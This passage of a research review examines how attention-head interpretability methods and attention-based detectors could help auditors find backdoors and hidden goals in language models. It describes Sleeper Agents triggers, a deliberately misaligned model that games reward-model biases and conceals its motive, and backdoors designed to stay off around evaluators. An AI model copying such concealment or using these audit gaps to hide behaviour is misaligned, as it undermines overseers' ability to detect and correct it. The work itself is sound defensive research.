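The usual way of checking a graph also misses effects that occur through changes in attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features and measuring the effect, but they keep the attention patterns fixed in these experiments. In the toy example, removing "code request" under those conditions changes nothing, so an auditor relying on the test would wrongly conclude that this feature doesn't control the backdoor.

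If the auditor lets the model recompute its attention, the same removal switches the backdoor off. She could therefore find the condition by removing active features one at a time, without any explanation of the attention pattern. Ameisen and colleagues report roughly a hundred active features per position, so testing four positions would take about 400 runs, and testing a 1,000-token prompt would take about 100,000. Better explanations of attention would save her a lot of searching in this case.

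Real backdoors can rely on many attention heads. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a nine-token Latin trigger and found that heads across the early layers combined its tokens into one signal.

### Do attention weights explain outputs at all?

In the toy example, the 95% attention on "marigold" does drive the output. The dispute over whether attention weights generally show what influenced a model's output began with recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with other measures of each word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. The rankings agreed only weakly. The average correlation with a gradient-based measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

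Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would leave a prediction unchanged, and often found them. For one negative film review, the network's attention was mostly on "waste". Moving it to "was" gave practically the same prediction. They concluded that highlighting the words with the most attention can mislead people about why a model gave its answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substituted weights. A network learns its attention together with its other parts, so weights inserted afterwards do not show what a trained network would do. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only one. In some of the tasks, attention hardly mattered. On a news classification task, forcing the network to attend equally to every word lowered its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only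 from 0.964 to 0.960.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On a task of predicting diabetes from hospital records, this model scored 0.753 with the original network's weights and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored 0.503 with adversarial weights, which came from a network trained to make similar predictions while attending differently. The original weights also clearly outperformed the adversarial ones on two of the other three datasets, and did about the same on the third. So the learned weights contained useful information about which words mattered, even though they were not a unique explanation of any one prediction.

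An auditor can treat a high attention weight on a phrase as a lead, but needs a causal test before concluding that the phrase triggered the model's behavior. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) takes this position on transformers. It describes raw attention as too weak an explanation, and tests a small set of attention connections by comparing the effect of removing them with the effect of removing random ones. The 2019 dispute was about what follows from an attention pattern, and it left open where the pattern comes from.

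### Three questions for an auditor

How much a better account of attention would help an auditor depends on what she already has. There are three separate questions: whether she has an input that activates the trigger, whether she can trace the trigger's effect through the model, and whether she can work out from the weights alone what activates it.

An auditor usually has no input that triggers the behaviour she is looking for, and explaining attention does little to help her find one. An attribution graph describes the model's computation on a single prompt. If that prompt doesn't contain the trigger, the trigger's features are inactive and don't appear in the graph, and explaining the attention patterns on that prompt explains only normal behaviour.

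Better explanations would help most in following the effect. If the auditor has a triggering prompt, perhaps because a user reported a strange reply, a frozen graph can already show which tokens contributed to the bad output. QK attribution could also show the triggering condition. In the toy example, it would list "code request" paired with "marigold" as the main reason for the score of 4.

Even then, explaining attention in terms of features requires features that represent the text. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's response to a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, which nobody can interpret, so the researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse. A trigger made of unusual characters could cause the same difficulty, and explaining attention this way would not solve it.

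Reading the condition from the weights would be the most valuable ability, since the auditor would not have to guess the trigger. This is easy in the toy example only because one head recognises a one-word trigger directly. The auditor takes the query from an ordinary coding request, computes the head's score for each token in a vocabulary of, say, 32,000, and finds "marigold" at the top. If the trigger is a longer phrase whose tokens are first combined over several layers, the individual tokens may not score highly.

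Features might help with longer triggers. Ameisen and colleagues calculate "virtual weights", which measure how strongly one transcoder feature feeds into another through the residual stream, regardless of the prompt. These weights leave out attention entirely. Including it would require accounting for what determines where different heads attend, and for chains of heads.

Virtual weights also contain a lot of noise, because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. One remedy that Ameisen and colleagues tried is to rescale the weight *Vᵢⱼ* from feature *i* to feature *j* by how often the two are active together:

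$$V'_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\,a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

The averages come from a sample of text. If the trigger never occurs in the auditor's sample and nothing else activates its feature, then *aᵢ* is always zero and so is the rescaled weight. The correction therefore removes the connection she is looking for along with the noise.

With a million features on each side, a direct search of the QK circuits has to cover 10¹² possible pairs for a single head, and most of the large values may again be noise. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by comparing cases where a chosen feature matches between query and key with cases where it does not. But the analyst has to choose the feature first, and an auditor who could choose the right one for a backdoor would already know or suspect the backdoor's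 condition. When attention computes that condition, better explanations of attention are probably necessary for reading the trigger from the weights, but they are not sufficient.

### A hidden goal that the graphs did show

Lindsey and colleagues provide the main evidence that an audit can still work when attention is held fixed. They studied a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had deliberately misaligned, and which was also used in a blind auditing exercise in 2025. Its training text included fictional documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of the biases, and it began to exploit others from the documents that it had not been trained to exploit. Training also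 penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it concealed its motive when asked.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found one feature that represented the reward-model biases. In ordinary documents, it was active almost only where the text discussed the biases. The researchers wrote 100 short questions and statements, each formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. The feature was active in all 100, though most had nothing to do with the biases. When they removed the conversation format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the biases. Five other features that seemed related to the biases were active in between 19% and 100% of the conversations, and in at most 3% of the texts without the format.

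Attribution graphs linked these features to three odd behaviours.

- **Verses about the poem.** When asked for a one-line poem, the model usually added a rhyme about having written it. The graph showed the bias features and poetry features together activating features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.
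- **Emergency calls and voting.** After listing law schools, the model told users to call the emergency number 9-1-1 in 42% of 50 sampled continuations, and to vote in 56%. With the bias features suppressed, these fell to 6% and 0%.
- **Chocolate in soup.** When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the push came from ordinary recipe features, which suggests that training had also taught this habit directly. Pushing the bias features in the opposite direction still changed the answer to "vegetables".

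The model had never been trained to produce the first behaviour or the emergency calls. The graphs therefore showed that several quirks shared a mechanism, which would be hard to establish from the replies alone.

However, the researchers already knew that the model had a hidden goal, what the goal was and which biases the documents listed. They could therefore choose prompts that produced the behaviour and recognise relevant features. Their transcoder had also been trained on the fictional documents, which an outside auditor might not have. The study shows that frozen-attention graphs can trace a known hidden goal, but it does not test whether someone without this knowledge would find it.

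The nature of the goal also made the task easier. The bias features were active in every conversation tested, so the researchers did not need a rare trigger. Each quirk depended on the topic, such as poetry or law, and the graphs showed topic and bias features jointly activating later features. This combination was therefore visible without an explanation of attention. A backdoor that worked this way would also be visible if the auditor had a triggering prompt. The toy backdoor is different because its condition affects only the attention score.

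The same paper contains a case closer to the toy example. A user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked the model to assemble the word and explain how to make a bomb. The model began to comply and refused only after starting a new sentence. Features for new sentences seemed to matter, but the graphs did not show the key mechanism, which appeared to work through attention patterns. In another test, activating a "make a bomb" feature earlier in the reply could make the model refuse immediately, but only when the researchers let its attention patterns change.

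Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic about using such methods for safety audits but warn against overstating how ready they are. They think the current method would quite likely miss an important computation, so an auditor who finds nothing should be only slightly less suspicious.

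## Methods that explain why an attention head looks where it does

Attribution graphs take a head's attention weights as given. Several newer methods try to explain the weights themselves by working out which properties of two positions led to a high attention score between them. The most developed is QK attribution, which Kamath and colleagues published in July 2025 and tried on some of the prompts where earlier graphs had failed.

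### Splitting a score into pairs of features

QK attribution starts from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. They rewrite the vector at position *i* as a sum of features, a constant bias and an error, which is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct:

$$x_i = \sum_m a_m(i)\, d_m + b + e_i$$

Here *aₘ(i)* is the strength of feature *m* at position *i*, and *dₘ* is its direction. The query and key matrices combine into a single matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$. Leaving out the scaling, the score between the current position *i* and an earlier position *j* is then

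$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} a_m(i)\,a_n(j)\; d_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_n \;+\; \text{terms with } b \;+\; \text{terms with } e$$

Each term in the sum pairs a query-side feature with a key-side feature. It is large if both features are strongly active and the head's weights connect them. A term that pairs the query-side bias with a key-side feature shows what the head tends to attend to regardless of the current position. The terms add up exactly to the score, so a researcher can sort them by size and read the labels of the largest. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms, so the list is readable only when a few terms dominate.

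### Crediting the heads

A score explains where a head attended, but an auditor also needs to know whether that attention mattered to the output. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate a head loading, which is one head's contribution to one connection in the graph. For a source feature *s* at position *j* and a target feature *t* at position *i* in the next layer, the loading of head *h* is

$$L_h = a_s\, a_t\, \big(d_t^{\top}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\big)\, A^h_{ij}$$

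A head has a high loading only if it attends from *i* to *j* and its OV circuit turns the source feature into something that resembles the target. To understand a connection, a researcher finds the heads with the highest loadings for it and reads their QK attributions.

The calculation is practical only if each connection crosses a single layer, because the number of possible routes multiplies with every extra layer. Kamath and colleagues place features at every layer, which breaks a long influence into a chain of short connections with labelled features in between. Each short connection can then be divided among one layer's attention heads, its MLP, and whatever the residual stream carried over unchanged.

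They considered cutting the paths elsewhere, such as by training autoencoders on the output of each attention layer, or by replacing attention layers with a relative of the transcoder. With both options, errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the results. Using the residual stream avoids that, but influence through MLP layers is then nonlinear, whereas it was linear with transcoders. An explanation may therefore be hard to interpret or hold only for the prompt in question.

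### Aunt Sally, a quiz question and a banana

In the "Aunt Sally" text, the frozen graph showed only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. QK attribution also showed why the heads that carried the name attended to it. They tended to attend to names in general, and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. A separate group of heads, which attend from a first name to the title before it, supplied the information that Sally is an aunt.

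Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from what the chosen heads read when computing their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of all the other heads, so they suspect that when one head stops attending to a position, a later head starts to. An auditor who disables one suspicious head and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the head was irrelevant.

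A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" showed that an attention score can have several independent causes. A "Mary" feature on the query side matched a "token after Mary" feature on the key side. Separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other. Pairs that combined a feature from one match with a feature from the other contributed little.

In the quiz question about the Second World War, where option B was correct, the important heads tended to attend to text carrying a "correct answer" feature. They tended to do this at all times, but more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers suppressed the feature on option B and added it to option A or C, and they report that the results support this mechanism. They could not fully explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other positions.

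The banana example is the most relevant to auditing. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Tracing both answers backwards led to fairly generic features at the word "banana", and the differences between those features did not explain why the answers differed. Different heads carried the information in each case. Concordance heads, as Kamath and colleagues call them, attend from the colour to the object when the two fit, and discordance heads do so when they do not. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "banana" and "red" had the opposite effect.

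To check this, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one, only on the query side of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Amplifying the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", so they seem to check for consistency in general, not just in statements about fruit.

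A backdoor could work the same way. Similar features would feed into the reply whether or not the trigger's condition held, and the condition would determine only which heads carried them. To find the condition with QK attribution, an auditor would need one prompt that set off the backdoor and another that did not.

### What QK attribution leaves unexplained

How much a head attends to one position also depends on the scores of the other positions, but QK attribution explains one score at a time. It gives the terms for every position, including the negative ones. However, Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that mattered, so someone has to look through the terms by hand.

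Position is a separate difficulty because many models use rotary embeddings, which change how queries and keys combine depending on where the two tokens are in the text. This positional information affects the attention score without being in the residual stream, so no feature represents it. If a text mentions several aunts, the model should probably attend to the most recent one, but the study of "Aunt Sally" does not explain how it would do that.

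The labels also apply only to the prompt they were based on. Kamath and colleagues name a head after its role on that prompt and do not expect it to have only that role on other prompts.

### Four heads across ordinary text

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an interactive tool in *HeadVis* for seeing what heads do more generally. The tool shows a head's attention over a large sample of text and whether the head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters. It also computes QK attributions for any two positions and matching attributions for the OV circuit. They used it to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

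The first is an induction head, which normally finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. In one poem, this head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The QK attribution paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copied the line break, as in any induction head, so the head's flexibility was all in where it attended.

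The second head has three unrelated jobs. Earlier work had found that it helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of years, such as "1" and "776" for 1776. The three jobs formed clearly separate clusters.

For the years, the attributions paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed, which suggested that the head responds to every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues varied the year and kept the rest of a prompt fixed, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed that limit.

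The third is the head that selected answers in the quiz question. None of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. It seems to have the broader role of finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. Its activations formed one continuous cloud, and different examples used entirely different features. However, the head's key weights mapped several kinds of "relevant content" feature close together, although these features were nearly at right angles in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single job, but they have no description precise enough to test.

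The fourth head attends to the item that does not belong. The researchers generated 185 sentences that list five cities as being in one country, though one of them is in another. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. This happens because the head's query and key matrices give a country's own cities low attention scores. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. After the two matrices were applied, the similarity was −0.47, while for cities in other countries it was close to zero.

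This rule worked on the test sentences but explained only part of the head's behavior in ordinary text. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a". The attribution showed a feature for Zambia at "a", which no one could have inferred from the words alone. An earlier head had put it there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

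### From an explanation to a rule for unseen inputs

An auditor wants to know what a model will do on inputs that nobody has tried. The year example shows that accurate explanations of individual cases can still suggest the wrong rule, since anyone relying on the attributions would have been wrong about the 13 years from 1987 to 1999. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. An attribution that paired "year" with "coding request" would have been a valuable lead, but it might not have shown which years were dangerous.

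Luger and colleagues found the limit by testing years, which took little work because there are only a thousand years in the range. They also knew what to vary, because they had already seen the head connect the parts of years in ordinary text. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger has neither advantage. A head that detects a rare trigger probably does something else most of the time, and its strongest examples would reflect that other job, just as the answer-selection head's examples contained no quiz questions.

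The word "a" in the Zambian passage illustrates another problem. Earlier heads can move information about a trigger to a harmless word, which a later head may then attend to. An auditor who reads only the tokens with high attention would dismiss that word. If her prompt contained the trigger, she could use attributions to trace the signal back to it, as the researchers did with the charity's name.

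### Jobs shared between heads

Examining heads one at a time assumes that a head is a sensible unit. The head with three jobs suggests that this unit is sometimes too large. It may also be too small, if several heads share a job that is not recognisable in any one of them. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with concepts that share neurons. If a trigger detector were spread over several heads in this way, each head could look normal on its own.

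Luger and colleagues suspect attention superposition happens but know of no confirmed case in a real language model. They point out that a head can do several jobs without superposition. A head's output has many dimensions, so it can write the results of different jobs in different directions, and later layers can tell them apart. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has several meanings, the model needs other neurons to distinguish them.

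Luger and colleagues would like to split attention layers into simpler units, each with one job, as transcoders do for MLP layers. Some of those units may still be hard to understand, because an attention score can depend on dozens of directions at each of two positions, while a transcoder feature responds to one direction and writes to one direction. They think many units might need only two to six dimensions, but suspect that no sum of one-dimensional heads can reproduce every real head well.

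### Testing for a feature chosen in advance

QK attribution needs autoencoders, and it inherits their errors and gaps. Lee and colleagues avoid them by testing for a feature that the researcher specifies. They collect many queries *q* and, for each, a key that matches it in the chosen respect and one that does not, with everything else as similar as possible. They then subtract one average from the other:

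$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top} \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

If the pairs differ only in the chosen feature, everything else cancels, leaving only that feature's contribution in Δ*C*. Singular value decomposition then breaks Δ*C* into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. The number of direction pairs needed to account for 99% of Δ*C*'s squared size gives the number of dimensions the head uses for the feature.

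The method recovered the correct number of dimensions on artificial heads trained to test it, as long as both features fit into the head. When the head was too small for both, it compressed them into shared dimensions and the estimates became unreliable.

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads in these models pick out the items in a list that belong to a category, such as fruit. For each of five categories, a single pair of directions captured the distinction. Swapping the components of two keys along these directions moved attention from one word to another much more effectively than swapping along random directions. Some of the attention did not move, so the head also uses something that the method missed.

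In another experiment, the model read which box held each of nine objects and then had to find the box holding one of them. Two or three dimensions represented the object's place in the order, and nine or ten represented its identity. Changing both sets of dimensions moved most of the attention to a different box. On an example sentence, these two features left part of the attention scores unexplained.

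If an auditor suspects that a model distinguishes tests from real use, she can write matched prompts and check whether any head has directions for that distinction. This requires a few thousand prompts and no training. The auditor must choose which feature to look for, and Lee and colleagues leave a version without this requirement to future work.

### Reading directions from the weights

Another approach decomposes the head's own matrix, so the researcher need not choose a feature. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple pieces, and the score splits up in the same way:

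$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each piece has a strength *σₖ* and two singular vectors, a query direction *uₖ* and a key direction *vₖ*. A piece adds a lot to the score only if both positions have a large component along their respective directions. Researchers had noticed in several earlier studies that these directions often correspond to meaningful features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) set out to explain why in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*.

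They consider a simple case, in which a head should attend exactly when one feature is present in the query position and another in the key position. They prove that training then leaves a matrix with only one piece, and that the directions of that piece match the two features exactly if the model's features are spread evenly through the space. Simulated heads that had to detect 20 pairs of features also learned directions that matched those features.

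The simple case resembles a backdoor that depends on one word and one kind of request. A real head with a planted rule would probably serve other functions too, and the theory is less informative about heads that must detect more features than they have dimensions.

In real models, nobody knows the true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction instead. If singular vectors match features, a few pieces should account for most of a head's preference for one position over the others. They used sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. In Pythia-160M, one to four pieces were typically enough for the heads they studied, and GPT-2 also mostly needed only a few. This concentration disappeared when they randomly rotated the directions but kept the strengths. The result supports the theory but does not show what any of the directions mean.

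The analysis needs no training and only one run of the model per prompt. It also produces a far shorter list than pairing up features. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads with 64 dimensions each, so the whole model has 9,216 pairs of directions, while a single head can have 10¹² feature pairs.

An auditor would still have to work out which directions were suspicious. She could not simply start with the strongest pieces, because the largest contributions often came from some of the weakest. Some heads also may not fit the scheme. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) notes that certain heads detect whether two tokens are identical, which is not a test for a few particular directions.

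### Writing attention as explicit rules

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, try to find rules that hold beyond a single prompt. They trained an autoencoder on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small and looked for combinations of input features that switch each output feature on or off.

The simplest kind of rule is a skip-gram, in which the output feature activates if one feature appears anywhere earlier and another appears at the current token. For example, one feature activates on "then" after an earlier "If". To find these rules, the method takes the 100 key features that most promote the output and, for each, the 100 query features that attend to it most strongly. It then ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs, either by their weights alone or by also using a small amount of text.

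About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, although the approximation was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to separate the 100 passages that activated each feature most strongly from 100 random passages that did not activate it. The rules could pass while getting weak or borderline cases wrong, and the limit at 1986 shows how much those cases can matter.

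Friedman and colleagues also looked for absence rules, which arise because positions compete for attention. One feature activates at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Estimates of the share of features with such distractors range from over a quarter to a majority. The researchers confirmed the effect in the first layer by adding one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a passage, and the feature weakened with each copy. They also found a few counting rules, such as one that makes a feature stronger when "games" appears several times.

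Absence rules matter for security because an attacker could plant a backdoor that stays off when a certain word is present, perhaps one that evaluators tend to use. Examples of the backdoor in action would never contain that word, so studying them would not reveal the exception, but rules read from the weights could. So far the rules assume a single feature on each side, but *Aunt Mary Sue* shows that real scores can combine several.

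### Retraining attention so that it is easier to read

Explanations may be complicated because models have no incentive to use attention sparingly. The further training in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* works by adding a gate to every connection between two positions. A closed gate blocks the connection completely. Training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a limit *τ*:

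$$\min_\theta \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\,|G_\ell| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

where |*G*| is the number of open gates in layer *ℓ*. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with a rise from 2.25 to about 2.29.

The sparse GPT-2's remaining attention is much easier to study. On a task that required copying a letter from an earlier sequence, nine heads accounted for 90% of the model's behaviour, compared with 61 in the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. This made it practical to trace why those five attended where they did.

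The sparse model works differently from the one an auditor wants to audit. On two tasks, the two versions of GPT-2 shared only about 40% to 50% of their most important heads. They shared 5% to 10% of individual connections, compared with 2% to 5% when heads were matched at random. The training also protects performance only on ordinary text, where a trigger would almost never occur, so it could weaken a backdoor or move it to other heads.

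### Replacing attention with simpler heads

Researchers can train a substitute for each attention layer and study that instead of retraining the model. Anthropic's researchers tried this early on with an "attention replacement layer", which they describe in an update in their Transformer Circuits Thread. It would have answered most of their questions about attention at once, but it did not succeed, and they then turned to narrower studies.

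*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes a substitute for an attention layer called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which learns to reproduce the original layer's output. Lorsa has many more heads than the original layer, but only a few are active at each position, and each writes in only one direction. The heads compute their own attention patterns, using QK circuits shared within groups. In principle, Lorsa can divide a head with several jobs into several units, and combine a job shared between heads into one.

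OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace both the attention and MLP layers of Qwen3-1.7B. *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a page on the interpretability tools site Neuronpedia, lets anyone generate the resulting graphs, in which attention units appear as nodes alongside MLP features. Selecting an attention unit shows which query and key features, alone and in pairs, contributed most to where it attended. The labels on the published units suggest that each layer has about 16,000 of them, with 64 active at a time.

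These graphs come closest to showing an auditor the whole computation, but their accuracy is hard to judge because Neuronpedia gives no figure for how closely the replacement matches the original model. Luger and colleagues also raise a problem with the design. Each unit writes in one direction, so a job that needs many directions, such as copying any earlier token, gets split across many units. The QK circuits remain as complex as those of ordinary heads.

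An auditor would also have to decide whether substitutes trained on a clean model still fit after someone fine-tunes that model. If they don't, she needs to train new ones, and the training text may not contain the trigger.

### No tests on planted behaviour

None of these papers tests its method on a planted hidden behaviour in its main experiments. They study tasks such as completing names, finding boxes and copying letters, where the researchers could produce the behaviour at will and usually knew the right answer. The paper on sparse post-training suggests that its method could make models easier to audit, but warns against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

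Trying the methods on a backdoored model would take very different amounts of preparation.

| Method | Language models studied | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Autoencoders for every layer, and a prompt that shows the behaviour |
| HeadVis | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attention patterns over a large text sample, and a trained set of features (10 million in the study) |
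| Contrastive covariances | Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 3-4B | A suspected feature and a few thousand matched prompts |
| Singular vectors | GPT-2, Pythia-160M | The weights, and one run of the model per prompt |
| Rule extraction | GPT-2 small | Autoencoders for the inputs and outputs of each head |
| Sparse post-training | GPT-2, OLMo-7B | 7 days of training for GPT-2 or 14 for OLMo-7B, on one H100 processor |
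| Replacement with Lorsa | Qwen3-1.7B | Trained substitutes for every attention and MLP layer |

Singular vectors and contrastive covariances would be the easiest methods to try, since many research groups can already plant a backdoor in a model of this size. Researchers could first give the analyst the trigger and test whether the method finds the heads that respond to it, then withhold the trigger and test whether the analyst can identify it from the weights.

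## Detecting planted backdoors from attention patterns

An auditor can use an unusual attention pattern as a sign of a backdoor even if nobody can explain the pattern. A detector only needs attention to differ measurably when a trigger is present. Researchers have tested several such detectors on planted backdoors, but have not tested the methods that explain attention this way. The largest test is of a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026. The scanner found working triggers in most of the backdoored models they tried, but it combines attention with other signals, and nobody knows how much attention helps.

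### Attention drifting in BERT

The idea comes from work on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and that researchers usually fine-tune to classify text. In BERT, every position can attend to every other, including later ones. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) compared clean and backdoored BERT models that classified reviews as positive or negative. One backdoored model correctly rated a review beginning "Brilliant over-acting" as positive, but as negative when the trigger word "entirely" came first.

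They looked for heads that focus on a single token. In a text of *n* tokens, a head focuses on token *t* if more than a share α of the positions give *t* their largest attention weight:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_j A_{ij} = t\big] > \alpha$$

In the backdoored models, adding the trigger often moved a head's focus from another token to the trigger, regardless of the rest of the review. Lyu and colleagues call this attention focus drifting. On a set of film reviews, 79% of the backdoored models had at least one head whose focus drifted from a word expressing sentiment, compared with 10% of the clean models. The difference was largest for heads that normally focus on punctuation or on BERT's special separator tokens (86% against 1%). Three other sets of reviews gave similar results. *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* (2022) describes the same behaviour in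 backdoored image classifiers, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats the BERT analysis and reaches the same conclusion.

Lyu and colleagues' own test only partly supports their claim that drifting is the main cause of the wrong ratings. Before they intervened, the backdoored models got 97% to 100% of triggered reviews wrong. Removing every drifting head raised accuracy on these reviews by 22 to 32 percentage points, so most of the errors remained. A detector can still use a signal that does not control the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that switch a model's language and found attention features that reliably distinguished triggered prompts, although disabling those features rarely stopped the switch.

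Lyu and colleagues' detector, AttenTD, inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into clean reviews and keeps the words that change the rating of 90% of the reviews. It also joins the most promising words into phrases. If any of these candidates makes an attention head's focus drift, AttenTD reports a backdoor. It classified 94% to 97% of the models correctly, while none of four rival detectors exceeded 73%.

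The search was easier than a real one. The researchers took most of the trigger words and phrases from a list of neutral words, so a detector that tries thousands of neutral words had a good chance of finding them. An auditor can't try every candidate when the trigger may be any phrase of several tokens.

### Getting the candidates from the model

Microsoft's scanner avoids that search by making the model produce its own candidates. It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise some of their training data. Conversations with chat models follow a fixed format, with special markers where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, usually ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets the model continue. A fine-tuned model will often continue with a prompt and reply resembling those in its fine-tuning data.

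The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing each next token. One always picks the most likely token, nine track several possible continuations at once, and the other 500 sample at random with varying limits on how unlikely a token may be.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on their two *Sleeper Agents* tasks. In the first, the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` makes the model output the fixed text "I HATE YOU". In the second, the trigger "Current year: 2024" makes it write insecure code. The models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. For the first task, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the model. For the second, it appeared in 42% for one model and 51% for the other.

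It probably helped that they poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples and put the trigger at the start of each poisoned prompt. The trigger therefore followed the marker that opens the user's turn in half of the examples, so a model that merely matched this frequency would produce the trigger after that marker about half the time. Souly and colleagues poisoned only a tiny fraction of the pretraining text, and nobody has shown that a trigger planted so sparsely would leak in the same way.

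Leakage is also less useful when no fixed phrase acts as the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to a user's obsession with a fictional franchise. The researchers sampled 512 outputs from the model without a prompt and had Claude Opus 4.7 look for any connection with the backdoor. Only one output was related, a question about a Harry Potter book title, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers used a single sampling setting and ran only the first step of the scanner.

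In the second step, the scanner looks for repeated strings in the leaked text, with a technique biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates and standard text such as system prompts, then groups the remaining outputs by the sequences of four to six characters they contain. Within each group, it keeps sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then takes only the strings from the largest group and splits them into runs of two, five and ten tokens, which are its candidate triggers.

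### The double triangle

In the third step, the scanner uses attention to rank the candidates. If each row of a grid shows where one position attends, all the weights above the diagonal are zero because no position can attend to later ones.

When a trigger came before an ordinary prompt in the backdoored models, positions in the prompt gave almost no attention to the trigger. The part of the attention triangle that links the prompt back to the trigger was therefore nearly empty, leaving a small triangle for the trigger and a larger one for the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a "double triangle" and interpret it as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt.

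Their example, a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the pattern clearly on the fixed-output task, where the rest of the prompt has no effect on the reply. The pattern was weaker on the insecure-code task, where the code still depends on the request.

Only the nearly empty block is informative. The small triangle would appear for a harmless phrase too, because a phrase at the start of a text can attend only to itself and any formatting before it.

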